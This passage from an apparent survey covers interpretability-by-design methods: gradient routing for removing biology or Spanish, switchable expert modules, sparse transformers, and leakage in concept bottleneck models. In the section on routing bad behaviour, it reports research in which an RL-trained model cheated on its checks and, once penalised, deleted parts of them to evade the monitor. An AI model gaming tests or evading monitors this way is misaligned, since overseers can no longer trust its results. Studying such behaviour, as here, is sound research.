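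Besides missing labels, another difficulty is that abilities can be entangled, meaning that learning one brings the other with it. Cloud and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained only on the digits 0–4 could also reconstruct 5–9 quite well, presumably because all digits share similar strokes. Biology presents the same problem, since much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. When two abilities are entangled, removing one may unavoidably damage the other. Cloud and colleagues claim only that routing might make this trade-off less severe than filtering does.

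### Selective Gradient Masking

The original method has two weaknesses. Blocking a gradient at a neuron's output also changes what earlier layers learn, which disrupts training. The weights that carry the neurons' outputs onward can also still learn from the data that people wanted to confine. Shilov and colleagues address both with Selective Gradient Masking, which computes all gradients normally and then discards those for the parameters it protects.

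Before training, they reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted topic. In their main experiments this was 64 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. They divide the training data into three groups and treat each differently:

1. For text that they are confident is on the topic, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved part learns from it.
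2. For text that they are confident is not on the topic, they set the reserved part to zero, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
3. For all other text, the whole network makes the prediction and the whole network learns.

After training, they set the reserved part to zero permanently.

The first test tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, using children's stories in English and Spanish. Shilov and colleagues deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. Filtering quickly became less effective as this share grew, because a filtered model learns from every Spanish story the filter misses. Selective Gradient Masking lost effectiveness much more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it removed the language almost as thoroughly as a perfect filter. But the resulting model was slightly worse at English than the filtered model, about as good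 as the filtered model had been 80% of the way through training.

They also measured how much Spanish got into the rest of the network. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. Shilov and colleagues call this ratio, here about 0.7%, leakage, which is unrelated to the leakage of extra information through a concept's score. It fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. For the largest, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% even with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. This is encouraging because filtering can become less effective as models grow, since larger models can learn more from the few documents a filter misses. However, the larger models were also trained on more data, and all the models were thousands of times smaller than today's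 leading systems.

Shilov and colleagues tested for absorption directly by measuring how strongly each kind of text would change each part of the trained network, with no masks in place. Spanish text mostly changed the reserved part and had little effect on the rest of the network relative to the size of the rest. The separation was much weaker in the unreserved parameters, which received updates of similar size from both languages. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size.

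### Removing biology from Wikipedia

A second test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to remove. The labels came from Wikipedia's own article classifier, so the labeling errors were natural. For example, an article classed as geography might describe a region's animals. The researchers compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

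Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the paper reports each final loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38% less training. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95–96% | 95–96% | 99% |
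| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General topics | −10% | −15% | 5–6% |

The filters have negative penalties on general topics because the computation they saved was used to train on more general articles. On these figures the weak filter looks like a good choice, since it removed nearly as much biology with much less harm to medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models could learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that escape a filter, but these models were too small to test that. Their method does better on another comparison, because at any given level of general performance during training, its model had learned less biology than either filtered model.

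They also tested how hard it was to put the biology back. They trained each model on a half-and-half mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model that had never lost it. After Selective Gradient Masking this took 92 million tokens of biology, about seven times the 13 million needed after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model by corrupting its internal representations. Filtering did about as well as Selective Gradient Masking, since the strictly filtered model also needed 92 million tokens and the weakly filtered one 85 million. So Selective Gradient Masking probably removes most of the knowledge instead of hiding it.

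The version that removed biology best was poorly suited to keeping the reserved part for trusted users and deleting it for everyone else, because it had never learned biology well. Even with the reserved part in place, its compute penalty on the subject was 85%. A looser version, which let biology text change some shared parameters, had a penalty of 30% with the part in place and still 88% after deletion.

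### Modules that people can switch on and off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method specifically for giving different users different abilities. They call it GRAM, for Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules. Each layer has a large core that is always active and a small extra module for each restricted subject. The output is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ·Eᵢ(h_in),

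where Eᵢ is the core or one of the modules and mᵢ is 1 if it is switched on and 0 if it is off. Unlike in a mixture of experts, no router learns which modules to use. During training, the data labels decide. After training, whoever runs the model does.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns from the text, while the core and the other shared parameters learn only with a probability the designers set. Lowering this probability isolates virology better but makes the model worse at it. On general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes active too, so that the core works well with or without the modules.

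Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means equal performance. In a test with 26-million-parameter models and children's stories on 48 topics, they gave four topics their own modules. For topics whose module was on, GRAM had an average ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On stories about deadlines, a topic GRAM was meant to lack, its ratio was 0.61 and the filtered model's was 0.65. Even the filtered model's ratio is fairly high because predicting a story about deadlines mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English.

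They then trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. In this experiment, the shared parameters also learned from about half of the restricted batches, but switching a module off still removed its subject about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data. Further training on about half a million tokens of the subject recovered little more than it did in a filtered model. GRAM produced all five versions of the model in one training run, while filtering needed a separate run for each.

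A simpler method did just as well in this comparison. It trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each subject, using a common technique called LoRA. But GRAM did better in two further tests. Virology performance stayed the same when all four GRAM modules were on, whereas combining the four LoRA add-ons made every subject worse. One GRAM training run therefore gives 16 usable combinations of modules. In the second test, half the data had no labels. On subjects the models were meant to lack, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both had 0.85. GRAM kept all its modules active on unlabelled text, so the right module could learn from it, while the other two methods had to treat that text as general.

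Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. On the missing subject, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size, though Roland and colleagues point out in an accompanying post that the larger models still did better than the smaller ones in absolute terms. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and the 5-billion-parameter model did surprisingly well on the subject it kept. Roland and colleagues attribute this to its training settings and mark their guess at the correct value with a dotted line, so its result is little evidence of how GRAM scales.

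The research company AE Studio carried out this work with Anthropic, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes it as preliminary. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The experiments scored models only on how well they predicted the next token, so nobody knows how much switching off the virology module would hinder someone trying to do laboratory work. Roland and colleagues add that GRAM would be complicated for a developer to adopt, and that later training to make a model follow instructions could weaken the separation. Entanglement also remains a problem for GRAM, as it does for filtering.

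### Routing bad behaviour

Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open problem. A real classifier may miss the same kind of example every time. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied this case in models that learn from rewards by trial and error. Such models often earn the reward by cheating. If training penalises the cheating that a monitor detects, a model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

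In their main experiment, Ward and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an open language model, arithmetic puzzles and let it return both a solution and the code that checked the solution. The model could cheat in three ways, but a monitor could detect only one of them, replacing the check with one that always passes. Penalising this cheat eliminated it, but the model then deleted part of the check in about 26% of attempts. Ward and colleagues instead added two sets of neurons, without changing the reward. Training on attempts that the monitor flagged updated only the first set, and training on all other attempts updated both. By the end of training, the full model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the first set reduced cheating of all kinds to nearly zero, and the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more of a cheat-proof version of the puzzles than it had before training. When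 the model was trained with the same neurons but without this routing, it still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the deletion.

Absorption was probably not the reason, because there was little undetected cheating to absorb. The model already earned its reward with the cheat that the monitor could detect, so it never took up the others. In some smaller experiments, undetected cheating continued throughout training and the method still worked, so absorption may have contributed there. But Ward and colleagues did not find the clear separation in gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported, and they call their evidence for absorption weak. The finding that routing can tolerate missing labels is therefore better supported than absorption, the usual explanation for it.

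### Experts for labelled domains

Another way to decide where knowledge goes is to give each kind of text its own expert. *DEMix Layers* (2021) does this with labels that record where a text came from. Each layer has one expert per domain, and only that expert processes the domain's text during training. After training, people can mix experts for unfamiliar text, add an expert for a new domain or remove one. This is the design that failed on unlabelled forest stories. Roland and colleagues found that it also does badly when some domains have little data, because each expert has to learn basic language for itself. People also have to choose the domains, which critics of predefined domains consider the design's main fault.

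Branch-Train-MiX starts with complete models that developers have trained separately on different domains. It copies their feed-forward layers, which do much of the processing between attention steps, into a mixture of experts and averages the remaining parameters. It then trains the combined model on data from all the domains, so whoever runs this step needs access to all of that data.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this last step so that organisations can contribute without sharing their data. Each data owner starts from the same public model, copies its feed-forward layers and trains the copy alongside the original, which stays frozen with the rest of the model, so the new expert learns to work with the public one. The owner also trains a vector rᵢ to represent the domain, starting from the average of vectors for its documents. The router scores expert i on a token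 x as rᵢ·x plus a negative constant, which makes it harder for a new expert to displace the public one. To combine the experts, the developers only need to put these vectors together.

The full model had eight experts and 37 billion parameters. A smaller version with four experts averaged 47.8 on a range of tests. An ordinary mixture of experts with access to all the data scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Removing the news expert made the full model worse at writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks. No other part of the model was trained on an owner's data, so removing that owner's expert is guaranteed to remove the data's influence, which gradient routing does not guarantee. But the model keeps anything it learned about the same subject from other sources.

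Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, object that strict separation stops a model from learning what its sources have in common. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a separate source. Every layer had 500 shared neurons that were always active and a pool of 8,000 others, of which each article activated its own pseudo-random selection of 100. Only active neurons learned from an article, so the shared neurons could learn from all of them. They argue that an article's selected neurons learn its unique facts first, because fewer other articles interfere with those neurons, and that the shared neurons keep what many articles repeat. Switching off an article's selected neurons removed most facts that appeared only in that article but kept facts that appeared elsewhere, much as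 retraining the model without the article would have. Their objection applies fully to *DEMix Layers*, but less to GRAM, whose core is active on every text and learns from some of the restricted ones.

### Fitting a network to a causal diagram

Gradient routing determines where a network learns something but not what it computes there. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues developed, specifies both. People draw a causal diagram of how the task should work and assign each intermediate variable to a block of neurons. Ward and colleagues classify this method as another form of mechanistic supervision.

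A network that adds three numbers can be trained to follow a diagram that first computes S = a + b and then S + c. The designer chooses a block of neurons to represent S. In one training step, the network processes the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). The training program then repeats the first calculation but replaces the block's values with those from the second. In the diagram, the same replacement changes S from 3 to 9, so the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12. The loss measures how far the network's output is from 12, and the training program uses its gradients to adjust the network. This is the same operation as activation patching, but used to train the network instead of testing it.

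After enough such steps, the block should have the same effect on the output as S has in the diagram. Nobody needs to label the values in the block, but the network can represent 9 in any form, so a person may still be unable to read the number directly. The method needs a diagram precise enough to give the right answer after every replacement, which is easy for addition but much harder for most ordinary text. Since the diagram supplies the training targets, the network also learns any mistakes in it.

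## The case for weaker constraints that let structure form in training

People who draw a causal diagram, list bird attributes or label topics may leave something out or divide the task badly. Some researchers therefore prefer to apply only a general constraint, such as forcing most connections to zero or restricting each document to a subset of the experts, and to name the parts once the model is trained.

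### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for leaving the categories to the data is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argues from the history of AI that researchers often try to build their own knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and which they find satisfying. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that puts far more computation into search and learning. He attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. If computing power were fixed, human knowledge would be almost the only thing a researcher could add, but the available power grows enormously over slightly more time than a typical project takes.

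The essay's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Early vision programs searched for edges and simple shapes, whereas modern networks keep only convolution (applying the same small detector at every position) and a few similar assumptions. Sutton does not object to convolution, so his argument allows some structure if it is general enough.

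The researchers in all these examples built in human knowledge to improve performance, not to let other people read how the program reached its answer. Sutton's essay gives a reason to expect that a bird classifier limited to 112 attributes will fall further behind as computation grows, but a hospital may accept lower accuracy in return for a model its doctors can check. His argument still matters indirectly to that hospital, because few people will use a readable model that is much weaker than the alternatives.

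Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only the methods that can discover this complexity. If that is right, a list of concepts written in advance will miss most of what a model needs, but the structure that training finds may also be too complex for anyone to read. Mixtures of experts are a good case to examine, since their designers supply separate parts and let training determine what each part does.

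### Why ordinary experts are hard to read

The developers of Mixtral, an open mixture of experts, looked for experts that handled particular topics and saw no obvious pattern. Lasy and colleagues explain that a layer typically has between 8 and 128 experts and text contains far more fine-grained subjects than that, so each expert has to handle several. Experts would be readable if similar subjects shared an expert, but the results for gpt-oss-20b showed that they mostly don't. The results for OLMoE, a smaller open model, are nearly the same. One expert responds both to preprocessor directives in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

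Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why experts don't each specialize in one subject. The first is interference. Herbs and preprocessor directives almost never occur together, so one expert can handle both without confusing them, while two similar subjects would often be active at once and interfere with each other. The second is the loss term that spreads tokens evenly across experts. A training batch with only a few documents covers only a few subjects, so all the experts can be used equally only if each subject is split among many of them.

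Other researchers have found experts that seem to specialise. Some deleted half of a model's experts and found that the model kept most of its ability to write code. Others found experts that are used more for one language than for others. Lasy and colleagues argue that such results show an expert takes part in a task, but not that it does only that task. For example, an expert may often process Spanish even though Spanish is only a small fraction of what it processes.

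Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, reconcile the two sets of findings by looking at the neurons inside the experts. They score the importance of neuron i for a collection of text as

Iᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ · √( Σₜ [p(t)·aᵢ(t)]² ),

where aᵢ(t) is the neuron's activation on token t, p(t) is the weight that the router gives its expert, and ‖wᵢ‖ is the size of the vector through which the neuron affects the layer's output. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it is active, the router uses its expert, and its output is large.

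They applied this score to six models and nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, mostly in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. For each group, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Two separate samples from the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different groups shared 15–24%. Chance would give about 6%. On average, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons selected for only one group. Those experts also contained neurons for other subjects, so a router can send medical text to some experts more often even though no expert is devoted to medicine.

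The researchers chose the nine groups themselves, so we can't tell from their study whether these are the main divisions in the models. One result suggests that question format is another division, which few people would think to include in a list of domains. For the same subject, the important neurons for multiple-choice and open-ended questions overlapped by only about 35%, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format.

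Models with smaller experts may be easier to read. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model whose experts are so small that each can add only one direction to the layer's output. About 15% of these experts specialise in one kind of content, such as places, emotions or military terms. Lasy and colleagues point out that other models with very large numbers of experts are also easier to read, but need more experts than is efficient. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that people should not expect routing to match human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it.

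### One pool of experts for each document

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) gives the router such an objective without naming any subjects. Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so the router must select experts for all of them from one limited pool, which can differ between documents. If the router keeps selecting the same experts for medical documents, those experts come to specialise in medicine, even though people supply only the document boundaries.

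As usual, the router gives each token t a probability pₜ(i) for every expert i. For a document of T tokens, training then proceeds as follows:

1. Average the probabilities over the document, which gives (1/T)·Σₜ pₜ(i) for each expert.
2. Put the d experts with the highest averages into the document's pool D.
3. Set the probability of every expert outside D to zero and rescale the rest, so that p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σⱼ∈D pₜ(j).
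4. For each token, use the k experts with the highest p̂ₜ(i).

Suppose a token's probabilities are 0.3 for expert A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C, and the pool contains only A and C. Then B's probability drops to 0, A's rises to 0.75 and C's to 0.25.

The number d controls how strong the constraint is. If d equals k, every token in a document uses the same experts. The model becomes an ordinary mixture of experts when d equals the total number of experts. A model trained with one fixed value of d later worked well only with groups of that size, so Wang and colleagues drew d at random for each document.

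They also ran into the conflict that Lasy and colleagues describe. When they balanced the load over only a few documents at a time, the balancing loss spread each document's tokens across experts while the pool kept them together, and training became unstable. Balancing over many more documents solved this. The ordinary mixture they trained for comparison appears to have used the wider balancing too, but its routing still followed grammar more than subject. Small batches are therefore probably not the only reason that ordinary experts are hard to read.

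Their main model has 14 billion parameters, about one billion of them active on any token, and 128 experts in each layer. They trained it on a trillion tokens. To test whether its experts form usable groups, they ranked the experts by how much the router used them on sample questions from each subject area of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two large sets of exam questions, then deleted all but the highest-ranked. With 25% of the experts left, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for the ordinary mixture-of-experts model. With 12.5% left, it fell by about 3 points, compared with 15. A single prompt with a few worked examples was enough to choose a good group.

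With all its experts in place, the model scores about as well as the ordinary mixture, though it is slightly behind on four of the five sets of tests:

| Tests | EMO | Ordinary mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.1 | 63.9 |
| Five question-answering tests | 57.9 | 59.7 |
| MMLU | 42.8 | 42.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 12.0 | 13.9 |

Guessing would get 25% on MMLU, so a model at 42.8% has little ability to lose, and the drops may not be as small in stronger models. Wang and colleagues also left the catch-all category "other" out of their averages. In an earlier test with less training, small groups of experts did worse on that category than small models trained from scratch. The researchers take this as further evidence that the groups are specialised, which is reasonable, since miscellaneous questions have no single subject for a group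 to cover.

EMO's groups are much closer to human categories than those in an ordinary mixture. Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters by how the router treated them, and a language model described each cluster. The descriptions for the ordinary mixture included "prepositions" and "definite articles", while those for EMO included health, news reporting, and US politics and elections.

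The deletion tests show that a group of experts is sufficient for its subject but not that it is necessary, because Wang and colleagues did not remove the medical experts and check whether the model lost its medical ability. They suggest that a developer could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content in a product for children, but they leave this to future work. A developer who wants to delete knowledge of virology has much better evidence for gradient routing, which was tested on that kind of deletion.

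Two of the three researchers had also worked on *FlexOlmo*, which gives each data owner's domain its own expert, and they now object to domains that people define beforehand. Labels for a whole training set are hard to obtain and often ambiguous, and they carry the biases of whoever chose the categories. Fixed domains are also hard to apply to a new subject that fits none of them. Wang and colleagues also argue that training separately on each domain restricts what a model can learn and lowers its overall performance. Their experiments don't test this last claim, because they compare EMO with ordinary mixtures and not with a model trained on labelled domains.

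EMO also relies on a human assumption, that each document has one domain, though this is a much weaker structural prior than a list of domains. The assumption suits a news story better than a court judgment about a vaccine patent, which involves both law and medicine. It could also make dangerous knowledge harder to isolate, because EMO would send a hazardous passage in a harmless document to whichever experts suit the rest of the document.

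### Forcing most connections to zero

Another general constraint limits how many connections each neuron can have. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that ordinary networks are hard to read because they spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. Spreading a concept out is harder when each neuron can have only a few connections.

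The OpenAI researchers trained small transformers, the standard design for language models, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, but less strictly, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

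To test whether this made the models easier to read, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to end a string. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that still did the task well when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance.

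Some of the circuits are simple enough to describe in full. The one that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another records whether the mark is single or double. Later in the text, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the output.

A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average and correctly predicted that the model would then close a nested list with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a new failure is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit. However, the team examined only three circuits this closely,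 chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day of work on each.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total number of parameters, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues report that this was still difficult in November 2026. In a comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of Gao and Rajaram's team calls having to train a new model a downside, which they accept because it makes the circuits so clean. The team doesn't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones. They hope instead to use sparse models to study ordinary ones, and they have trained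 some together with "bridges" that translate between the two. By changing the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model, they made an ordinary model more likely to choose the other kind of mark.

Another weakness is that the search for small circuits can find one that performs a task the model never learned. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then tried a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a man's name and action with "is" and a woman's with "when". The model had never learned this rule, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. A real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

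In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that paired a man with a woman, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also gives the right answer. The search often found a readable circuit that failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model still got 81% of those sentences right, so the circuit did not show how the model chose the pronoun. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. Drori set the deleted parts to zero and suspects that using their averages might have given more faithful circuits. Even so, the 16-fold figure is weaker evidence of readability than it first appears.

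Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this search by examining one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". To test a rule f, they keep the weight at zero except where f applies and compute

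recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀).

Here L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_∅ is the loss with the weight set to zero everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only where f applies. For a good rule, recovery is near 1, and restoring the weight only where the rule does *not* apply recovers almost nothing. Rules that apply to more than half of all tokens don't count.

In one of Gao, Rajaram and colleagues' sparse models, 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed on text the language model had not seen. The figure was 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori had trained on stories, and 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule, partly because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and so could not express something like "inside an open string". A rule also describes when a weight matters, not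 what it computes.

Limiting only how many neurons are active may hurt performance much less than limiting connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can respond to any token. A language model described 100 of the neurons, then used each description to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. One neuron responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. Across 35 small models, making the layers about 2.3 times wider would make up for the performance lost by reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8. Nobody knows whether these results hold for large models.

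### Parts that have no name

The main objection to letting a model learn its own categories from data is that it may learn ones that people have no word for. If a neuron responds to narrowed joints, a certain brand of scanner and the letter R, a radiologist can't use its activation to determine whether the model has detected a narrowed joint.

One reply is that people can find names afterwards, with help from language models. RouterInterp, a method by Lasy and colleagues, gives a language model passages that contain a particular feature, only some of which the router sent to a given expert. The model writes a description of the expert, and another language model uses it to predict the routing of new text. The descriptions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Predictions based on the words each expert processes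 most often scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always predicting "yes" would score 0.26. The descriptions therefore capture some of an expert's behaviour, but anyone who relied on them would often be wrong. They also tend to be lists of unrelated things, which are less useful for checking or correcting a model than a single concept would be.

People can also choose a training pressure that leads to more familiar categories. EMO does this fairly well, and the Sparse Transformer does it in a very small model. Still, the learned categories never match the familiar ones completely. EMO has a cluster that handles only the first token of each document, which is easy to explain because the model has no context yet, but nobody would have included it in a list of subjects.

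Names are unnecessary for some purposes. A developer can choose EMO's experts for a task from a few examples, without knowing what those experts have in common. Researchers looking for unforeseen dangers also don't need names fixed in advance.

These replies all assume that the parts are simple enough to understand once someone finds them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail for more capable models, which might perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. Even if every part had a clear meaning, a radiologist might find that none of them measured joint space.

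## Whether models carry hidden information through or around the concept layer

A designer who names concepts in advance can make sure one unit in a knee X-ray model estimates joint space. But the number this unit passes on may also carry other information, which the rest of the model may use. A radiologist who reads "normal joint space: 0.9" would then see only part of what the model took from the X-ray.

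Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training does nothing to prevent concept units from carrying hidden information. The concept loss rewards a unit for containing everything about its concept but does not penalise it for containing more. A unit could even encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the concept loss.

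Mahinpei and colleagues raised the problem in 2021. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites them and two other groups for the finding that leakage occurs when the concept list is incomplete. The list is incomplete if the photograph would still help someone who knew the true value of every concept to predict the answer.

### One number with two messages

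Suppose a model must distinguish two species, A and B, using only the concept "striped". Both species are striped, so the true concept value is 1 for both and doesn't distinguish them. But the network g can output a concept value c of 0.99 for species A and 0.90 for species B. The second step, f, can then compute the score 100c − 95 and choose A if the score is positive. The scores are 4 for A and −5 for B, so the model is always right, even though its explanation is "striped" in both cases.

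Now an expert looks at a photograph of species B, sees that the animal is striped, and confirms this by setting c to 1. Although this value is correct, it raises the score to 5, and the model switches from the right answer, species B, to species A.

Joint training favors this code because it lowers the task loss more than it raises the concept loss. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, a value of 0.90 instead of 0.99 raises the concept loss for species B from 0.01 to 0.11. This adds about 0.05 to the average when the two species are equally common. But the code lowers the task loss from 0.69, when the model can only guess the species, to about 0.01. Giving the concept loss more weight may not remove the code, because the two values can move closer together while f multiplies the smaller gap by a larger number.

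Independent training avoids this particular problem because f learns from the true concept values, which are the same for both species, so the model has to guess between them. Koh and colleagues found that the error of one of their knee models rose when they inserted the true concepts, which suggests that something like the striped example happens in practice.

Almudévar and colleagues also object to the way people correct concepts. To enter "striped", someone has to know which internal value stands for it. If that value also depends on other things in the photograph, no single number is right. The standard solution treats each concept as yes-or-no and inverts the sigmoid function, but the inverse is infinite for a probability of 1. Koh and colleagues inserted percentiles instead. This convention makes the correction possible, but the percentiles may change f's output in ways that have nothing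 to do with stripes.

### Measuring leakage

Most measures of leakage use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y, which is 1 bit when y is one of two equally likely species. The mutual information I(a; b) is how much learning a reduces the uncertainty about b.

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the answer y when the true concepts c are already known:

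I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

In the striped example, the true concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species and the predicted value removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit. Nobody can calculate these entropies exactly for a real model, so Makonnen and colleagues estimate them by training one classifier to predict y from c alone and another to predict y from both c and ĉ, then comparing their losses.

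The researchers tested the measure on artificial data, where they could control the true leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 input numbers. Some of these determined the true concepts, while others affected only the "predicted" concepts and the answer. Moving more numbers into the first group should have reduced the leakage, and the estimates fell in nearly all configurations. They were less stable with more noise, and a few were negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information. The estimates also depended on the type of classifier, so comparisons between models should use the same type for both. The estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200.

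Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use two scores to separate two kinds of leakage. The concepts-task score compares how much the predicted and the true value of a concept reveal about the answer:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

The striped example gets the highest possible score, 1, because the true value reveals nothing about the species and the predicted value reveals everything. The interconcept score makes the same comparison between two concepts:

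ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ))).

Grey wings and grey backs often occur together, so the true values of these two concepts share some information. The score is above zero only if the predicted values share more information than the true values do.

Parisini and colleagues found that these scores strongly predict how a model behaves when people correct its concepts, and do so better than earlier measures. They also found that concept embedding models, which by design let through extra information about the answer, leaked information about other concepts too.

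The concepts-task score can miss leakage because it subtracts one total from another. If a badly predicted concept loses half a bit of its proper information about the answer and gains half a bit of other information about it, the score is zero. Makonnen and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because both of its classifiers receive the true concepts.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) applied both scores to a model that sorts news articles into categories from a photograph and a short summary. The jointly trained concept model was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the same network without a concept layer, but it still had substantial leakage. Concepts that the model detected poorly leaked significantly more about the category, and concepts that leaked more about the category also tended to leak more about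 each other.

According to Moreau and colleagues, Parisini and colleagues attributed leakage to too little concept supervision, an incomplete list of concepts, and an f of the wrong form. The form of f matters because, if the answer depends on a combination of concepts that a linear f cannot express, training can lower the loss by putting that combination into the concept values. Moreau and colleagues therefore replaced the linear f with one that learns a separate curve for each concept, which people can still plot. They also added a squared version of the concepts-task score to the training loss. They report that their method had the best balance of accuracy, concept detection and leakage among those they compared. However, they measured leakage with the same family of scores that they trained the model to reduce, so a check with a different measure would be more convincing.

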